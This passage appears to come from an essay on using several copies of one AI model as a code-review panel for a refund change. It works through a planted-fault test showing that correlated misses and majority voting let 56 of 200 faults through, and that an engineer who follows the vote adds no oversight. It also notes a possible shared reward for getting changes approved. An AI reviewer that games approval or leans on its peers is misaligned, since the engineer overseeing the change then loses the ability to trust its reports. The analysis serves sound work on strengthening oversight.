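1. **Does anyone obtain a new fact?** No. The copies only read the code. If one of them could run it, it might discover that submitting a request twice pays the refund twice.
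2. **Can the engineer check what the reviewers report?** A vote offers nothing to check. A specific request that triggers a double refund does, and the engineer can try it in a minute.
3. **What do the reviewers share?** They share weights, training data and the author's explanation, and perhaps a reward for getting changes approved. The company can easily withhold the explanation until each copy has recorded its own verdict.
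4. **How often do they all miss the same fault?** Nobody knows until the company tests them on changes with known faults.
5. **Who is responsible for the whole change?** Each copy can leave the hard part to the others, and the engineer can leave it to the copies. The company should name one reviewer who must test the complete refund process.
6. **What would a simpler procedure achieve?** The company should compare the panel with a single copy, and with a single copy that can run the code.

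To answer the fourth question, the company plants one fault in each of 200 old changes. Each copy, reviewing alone, misses 60 of them. If the misses were independent, all three copies would miss about 5 of the same faults, but they all miss 44. In another 12 changes, only one copy finds the fault and the other two outvote it. The majority vote therefore misses 56 faults, only 4 fewer than a single copy, and requires three times as many reviews.

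The company should also record the votes before and after discussion. If the copies only count one another's answers, discussion isn't expected to move them towards the truth, and the one copy that found a fault may withdraw its objection. Sending every specific objection to the engineer, whatever the vote, could recover the 12 faults that only one copy found. To catch any of the other 44, the company needs something the copies lack, such as a test run, a reviewer that has proved able to find those faults, or the engineer's own reading of the code.

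An engineer who always follows the vote lets through all 56 faults, or 28%, so the human approval adds nothing. If the engineer reads the code before seeing the vote and finds half of those 56, only 14% get through. The company can also measure this by including the engineer in the planted-fault test.
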